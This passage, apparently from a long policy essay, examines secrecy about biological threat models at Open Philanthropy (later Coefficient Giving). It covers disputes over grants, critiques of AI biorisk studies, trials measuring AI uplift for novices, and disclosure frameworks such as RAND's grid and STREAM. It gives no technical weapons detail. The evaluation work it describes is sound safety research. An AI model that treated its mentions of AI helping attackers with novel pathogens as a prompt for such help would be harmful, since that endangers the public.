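| Benefit needed in each pandemic | about $3,700 | about $16 |

A respirator that spares its owner one day of illness would probably be worth $16. People can buy one without believing in a secret threat, and the public can check its price, filter and shelf life. A benefit of $3,700 is much harder to show without assuming a worse pandemic, so Mir-Montazeri was right about the equipment she priced.

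Some of the replies to her made this point more generally. One commenter said that advocates can use the risk of natural pandemics to justify most policies for responding to a catastrophe, and the risk of laboratory accidents to justify many policies for preventing one. The commenter thought only a very small share of policies would need an argument about engineered weapons, but allowed that defence officials might respond better to deliberate threats, which fall within their remit.

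This makes it easier to get policies adopted, but it does not fully answer the complaint about candour. If an adviser recommends respirators because of an undisclosed weapon but cites influenza, the official hears a sound argument that isn't the adviser's actual reason, and may buy a stockpile sized for influenza. The reply is also weaker for safeguards meant mainly to stop attackers, such as strict screening of DNA orders, because how strict the screening should be depends on what an attacker could do.

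Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, argued that Open Philanthropy's money was drawing much of the field's experienced research capacity into work on global catastrophes, which she considers among the least likely biological risks. She worried that the scale of this spending could irreversibly change how people in the field think, and that the funder's influence had grown faster than academic scrutiny of it.

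Her criticism concerns priorities and power much more than secrecy. She has argued elsewhere that synthetic biology is harder than people assume and that terrorists have little interest in weapons of mass destruction. Seeing a secret threat model might change her mind about how hard synthetic biology is. But the funder gives great weight to unlikely events with enormous consequences, so even after full disclosure, she and its staff could agree on how likely such events are and still disagree about the budget.

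### Individual grants

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to Helena, an American organisation that runs both nonprofit projects and an investment business. Open Philanthropy publicly describes the grant only as support for Helena's "work on policy related to health security". In 2023 a critic asked why Open Philanthropy had chosen an organisation with no apparent record in the subject. The critic worked for one of Open Philanthropy's past grantees and had once applied unsuccessfully for a job at Open Philanthropy.

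Snyder-Beattie, who had investigated the grant himself, replied that he had been introduced to Helena that September, had made reference calls about its claims of impact, and had considered concerns like the critic's. He had decided there was enough of a case for a "hits-based bet", a grant that will probably achieve little but could achieve a great deal. He also said that the bar for funding was lower at the time. He denied any conflict of interest and said his contact with Helena consisted of three phone calls and some email.

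Snyder-Beattie did not mention information hazards. Several readers noticed that he had described his process without saying what Helena might achieve. One asked him to say so explicitly if he couldn't say more because he had promised confidentiality or because early discussion might spoil policy work. Others were surprised that anyone expected an explanation, because Open Philanthropy had never promised public reasons for its grants and had written about why it often gives none. Six months later, an uninvolved commenter wrote that Helena's recent work had fully justified the money, but that opinion does not show what Snyder-Beattie expected when he made the grant.

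Nothing in this episode looks like secrecy about weapons. The funder describes other biosecurity grants almost as briefly, including the much larger one to the Council on Strategic Risks. In a reply to Mir-Montazeri, the head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, another funder, gave ordinary reasons for such silence: the time it takes to write things up, relations with prospective donors, and public relations. The same grantmaker thought these obstacles would be easier to overcome than information hazards and hoped to publish more.

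A funder could therefore be much more open without revealing anything dangerous. The staff could have answered most of the questions about the Helena grant with a paragraph on what Helena planned to do, what success would look like and how likely they thought success was. Where confidentiality prevents this, the staff could name the kind of reason, such as a promise to the grantee or the risk of helping an attacker, because these reasons call for different amounts of trust.

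### Proposals for outside review

Mir-Montazeri suggested an advice line that newcomers could text to ask whether something is an information hazard and where they may discuss it. This would make the norm easier to follow and might stop nervous people from avoiding safe subjects. The line would not let anyone check the funder, because the person answering would be applying the same judgement that critics want to examine.

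She also proposed a moderated online forum with restricted membership, where members could compare strategies in more depth than they can in public. One person who replied to her backed the idea. Including threat models in the forum would be dangerous because one careless or dishonest member could copy everything. Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage private red-teaming partly for this reason. Without threat models, the forum would be safer but would add little to what outsiders know about *p*.

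Reviewers bound by confidentiality are more promising. During the Helena dispute, a commenter proposed that Open Philanthropy show its reasons for a contested grant to a few respected people under a non-disclosure agreement. They would rate, from one to seven, whether the funder had been open enough in the circumstances and whether the grant was reasonable given everything they had seen. The funder would publish the average, excluding extreme scores. The commenter thought this would be cumbersome and suitable only in rare cases. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the organisation's grants, replied that the idea of confidential reviewers was reasonable but did not promise to adopt it.

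The same arrangement could work for the size of the risk, where outsiders need it more. Reviewers could hear the withheld arguments in person and publish only their estimates of *p* for the two black-box scenarios, along with how much they disagreed. This would add little danger, because Snyder-Beattie already gives an overall figure in public and the new estimates would include no biology, though a high one might encourage an attacker slightly. Readers would learn whether people who don't work for him find his reasons convincing.

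Much would depend on who chose the reviewers. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for philanthropists, was published with two external reviews by named people, one of them Snyder-Beattie. This is a useful precedent for publishing reviews alongside a report, but reviewers of his own program would need to be people who do not depend on its money. They may be hard to find in a field with one dominant funder, and some would have to come from government laboratories, intelligence agencies or parts of biology that the program does not support. Including a known sceptic such as Lentzos would make a favourable verdict much more persuasive.

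The funder could also pay for an independent study of its effect on the field, as one reader of Lentzos's article suggested. The study, which would not need threat models, would cover which subjects researchers have taken up or dropped since the funding began and whether they would criticise the program openly.

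## Effects on public writing about catastrophic pandemics and AI

The norm limits what people can say publicly about why they expect a catastrophic pandemic, and Bakerlee and Alexanian admit that this has drawbacks. They imagine a reader complaining that such limits stunt people's understanding, and their answer begins "Agreed, it's awful". They write that caution can hinder coordination, constrain new ideas and make it harder for newcomers to work out what is going on. These drawbacks are fairly small in writing about respirators but much larger in writing about AI, where people use claims about biological weapons to argue for regulation.

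### The funder's own writing

In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2017), a two-page article in *Health Security*, Jaime Yassif, writing for the program, saw value in wider discussion of plausible worst cases. Yassif considered pandemics that could kill more than a hundred million people, expected other essential systems to fail as a result, and thought engineered pathogens might be more dangerous than natural ones. Yassif's practical suggestions were defensive, such as better diagnostic tests and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs.

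Eight years later Andrew Snyder-Beattie organised the whole subject around defences. In *The Four Pillars* (2025) he estimated that the first three, which include protective equipment, might achieve widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The fourth is medical treatment or vaccines developed after someone has identified the threat. He had a hunch that these could in theory work against any possible biological weapon, but he did not elaborate, and the reason he gave was the scope of the post rather than secrecy. Readers can check his prices now and his deadline in a year, but the post gives them no way to check the hunch.

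In the 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving's staff described threats more directly, naming mirror bacteria and viruses engineered with AI tools as possible sources of some of the biggest risks to humanity. They said they wanted to keep terrorists, states and AI agents from acquiring powerful biological weapons. Examples of work they might fund included a series of investigative articles, ways of explaining mirror life to the public, and tests of whether AI models can help experts with novel dangerous pathogens.

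The public writing therefore came to include two named threats and a plan with a stated cost and date, but not an account of how likely anyone is to make an AI-engineered virus. Naming mirror bacteria revealed nothing new, because scientists had already published their warning.

In 2022 the staff advised applicants against threat assessment, but Open Philanthropy said then that the approach "may be valuable in certain situations". The invitation to test AI models seems consistent with that position, and the staff did not announce any change of policy in 2026. Researchers can also test a model without publishing everything they find.

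### Why AI strains the norm

A respirator stockpile is worth having even if no secret weapon exists, but a proposal to restrict AI models because they would help attackers is justified only if that claim is true. If it is false, the restriction burdens researchers and companies with no benefit, so they can reasonably ask to see the evidence first.

Bakerlee and Alexanian treat AI as a partial exception to their advice against playing the attacker. As of March 2024, the published tests they knew of seemed "fairly responsible" to them, mainly because such tests could persuade policymakers or developers to improve security, and because the tests measured whether AI makes known routes to misuse easier rather than searching for new ones. Their list of safe topics therefore includes how well language models provide information about classic weapons agents, and the published methods for measuring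 this. But they warn that information about a model's ability to come up with ideas for novel weapons could be hazardous.

This distinction is sensible, but it leaves the public with the less important evidence. People in this field mostly do not fear that classic agents could threaten humanity's survival. In 2026, Coefficient Giving invited tests involving experts and novel pathogens, which are much more relevant to that risk but also closer to the material that Bakerlee and Alexanian would keep private.

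### The dispute over "Propaganda or Science"

In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, published *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on whether freely downloadable AI models would help bioterrorists. 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and also covered one experiment that came out while 1a3orn was writing the essay.

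The essay applies two tests to the evidence. Researchers should show that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a textbook, and that lack of this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. If nearly all the difficulty lies in materials or laboratory work, even a model that explains everything perfectly removes very little of it.

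1a3orn found that almost all of the evidence failed the first test. The table lists the main items and the Open Philanthropy funding that 1a3orn reported.

| Evidence | Comparison with ordinary internet search | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment in which students without graduate scientific training questioned chatbots | None | About $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the authors worked |
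| Later experiment by largely the same team, using people with some training in biology | No group that only searched | The same grant |
| Overview of ways AI might help attackers, with no experiment | Left as an open question | $77,000 to its author |
| Statement issued after a meeting run by Helena | None | $500,000 to Helena |
| Anthropic's summary of more than 150 hours of testing by experts | Claimed an advantage over the internet, but published no data | None reported |

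1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best of this evidence, but nobody outside the company could examine the data behind them. The essay also said that Open Philanthropy had given GovAI itself at least $5 million. It suggested that the pattern could mean either that Open Philanthropy had funded honest research that happened to lack a control group, or that it had paid for footnotes to support a ban it already wanted.

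The criticism of the experiments was correct. A researcher on the later experiment replied that some of it was justified. The team agreed that, without a group using only a search engine, they had not shown that the open models of the time made bioterrorism significantly easier for non-experts, but they stood by their concern about future models. Information hazards don't excuse leaving out a search-only group, because researchers can add one without revealing anything new about weapons.

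1a3orn described the policy proposals less fairly. According to the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, GovAI's paper said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky to release. The researchers who ran the later experiment had asked for legal liability and compulsory insurance rather than a ban, although one of them had elsewhere called for keeping future models closed.

The accusation about money is weaker still. Most of the grants went to organisations, which does not show that the funder ordered a particular result. An employee of another research group funded by Open Philanthropy wrote that in a year and a half they had heard of only one case of the funder asking for specific work. A commenter using the name James Smith pointed to research funded by Open Philanthropy that argued AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. But a funder can also shape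 a field by choosing people who already share its concerns, and neither reply rules this out.

The most useful exchange was about secrecy. A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded their work, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk. The employee thought the researchers' behaviour made more sense if they had been convinced partly by evidence too dangerous to share, but acknowledged that if someone misreads a secret example, nobody outside can correct them.

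1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding, and that it should say what would prove it wrong and pay critics to work with it. The employee replied that security laws often rest on private information, such as what intelligence agencies know about spying or nuclear threats. Another commenter cited the claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as an example of how easily a government that wants secret evidence can produce it.

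The comparison with intelligence agencies only partly supports the employee's position. Legislators can demand a classified briefing from an agency, and in many countries a committee or court supervises the agency. Nobody has comparable powers over a private research group. But the employee also said that only one step of the argument for liability depended on hazardous information, the claim that models without safeguards would soon pass both of 1a3orn's tests. Researchers can investigate much of that claim with harmless tasks.

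### What later studies published and withheld

In spring 2025, SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work that expert virologists find hard even with internet access. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) records a three-year grant that covers this period, but general support can fund any of an organisation's work, so the record does not show whether the program paid for the test.

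Outsiders can easily understand a score like this, but they can't easily check it, because they would need to know whether the questions resemble the problems that stop real attackers. Publishing all the questions and answers would let them find out, but it would also reveal expert troubleshooting advice and let developers train their models on it.

Comparisons between people with and without AI are easier to judge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices answered biology questions at a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made the same comparison in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the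 leading AI models of the time. Participants received only safety training and a short course on using AI. Over eight weeks, they attempted five harmless tasks, three of which formed the core sequence.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across all the computer-based tests | over 17% | about 5% |
| Score on the Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Completed the core laboratory sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
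| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

These experiments correspond closely to 1a3orn's two tests. On computer-based tasks, AI gave novices a good deal of information that they did not find by searching. In the laboratory, this information made little difference to whether novices finished their tasks, which suggests that other obstacles mattered more. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

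The laboratory result is uncertain because only nine people completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the others to do so. With so few successes, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In a later analysis combining all five tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

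Readers can work all this out because the team published almost everything that matters. They registered their main outcome in advance, kept the people assessing the work from knowing who had used AI, and published the standard for passing each task. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, each had a representative on that board. A board independent of the funders would have been better, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

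Readers can therefore judge whether AI helped these novices without seeing any hidden material, but they can't judge how far the result applies to an attack. That would require a threat model to decide how much it matters that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones have long since surpassed them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

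Even AI developers lack some relevant information. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and what they would need, partly because it could not access restricted information. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people than about novices. The best public trial studied novices, who are the less dangerous group if these experts are right.

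Coefficient Giving invited tests of whether AI can help experts, which would fill this gap, and its staff want evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action". That credibility will be hard to combine with secrecy. Demonstrating that a model can help an expert with a novel pathogen could alert attackers to the possibility, and the most convincing details might be the help the model gave. If the researchers leave those details out, sceptics may reasonably respond as 1a3orn did to Anthropic.

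### Attempts to make withholding orderly

RAND's disclosure framework, as Atanda and colleagues describe it, uses a five-by-five grid to convert likelihood and consequence scores into one of four risk groups.

| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need them |
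| Critical | Do not do the research |

The grid is least reliable for the events that worry Coefficient Giving most. Atanda and colleagues point out that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance fall into the same likelihood band. For an event that would kill 100 million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 at a 0.01% chance and 1 million at a 1% chance. They recommend especially careful judgement, and perhaps a direct calculation, for unlikely but very severe outcomes.

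The independent review is also weaker than its name suggests. RAND's leaders convene the reviewers when they think a case needs them, the group can include RAND's own staff, and it only gives advice. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the framework through unrestricted gifts to RAND, which states that donors have no influence over its findings. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions log their decisions and reasons, and consider publishing anonymised summaries or totals. If RAND published these, outsiders could at least see how often it withholds results and why.

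*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of what readers need from the reports in which AI developers describe their tests for chemical and biological misuse. Under it, developers should explain which threat a test is relevant to and what result would establish or rule out a dangerous ability. They should also give a sample question, describe how people performed on the same test, and report any notable disagreement about what the results mean. The checklist covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well on it with a poor test.

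McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave out any answer that would be hazardous to publish, show it to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. This goes further than RAND's procedure because someone outside the organisation sees the hidden material and comments on it publicly. It would also have answered much of 1a3orn's complaint about Anthropic's unpublished data. It is unclear whether the program paid for STREAM, but two of its authors worked at SecureBio and two at GovAI, both of which Open Philanthropy has funded.

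Outsiders can apply the checklist without anyone's permission. Reed and two colleagues (2025) used it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

There is no full agreement on what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting sorts information into three tiers. A study's main findings, its limitations and an outline of its methods are public, fully specified threat models go only to trusted networks, and specific weaknesses of a model stay private. STREAM recommends that developers explain the threat model publicly, so the two documents are compatible only if a general description is enough. It probably is for a test of novices, but for a test of experts and novel pathogens it may leave out what readers need to assess.

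More recent efforts focus on how people interpret the tests and who reports them. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is developing ways to compare results between organisations, and distinguishes what a test examines from what its results can show. SecureBio now assesses some models before release and has published reports independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. It plans to keep publishing such reports "when necessary and helpful for transparency and integrity", which leaves the decision to SecureBio.
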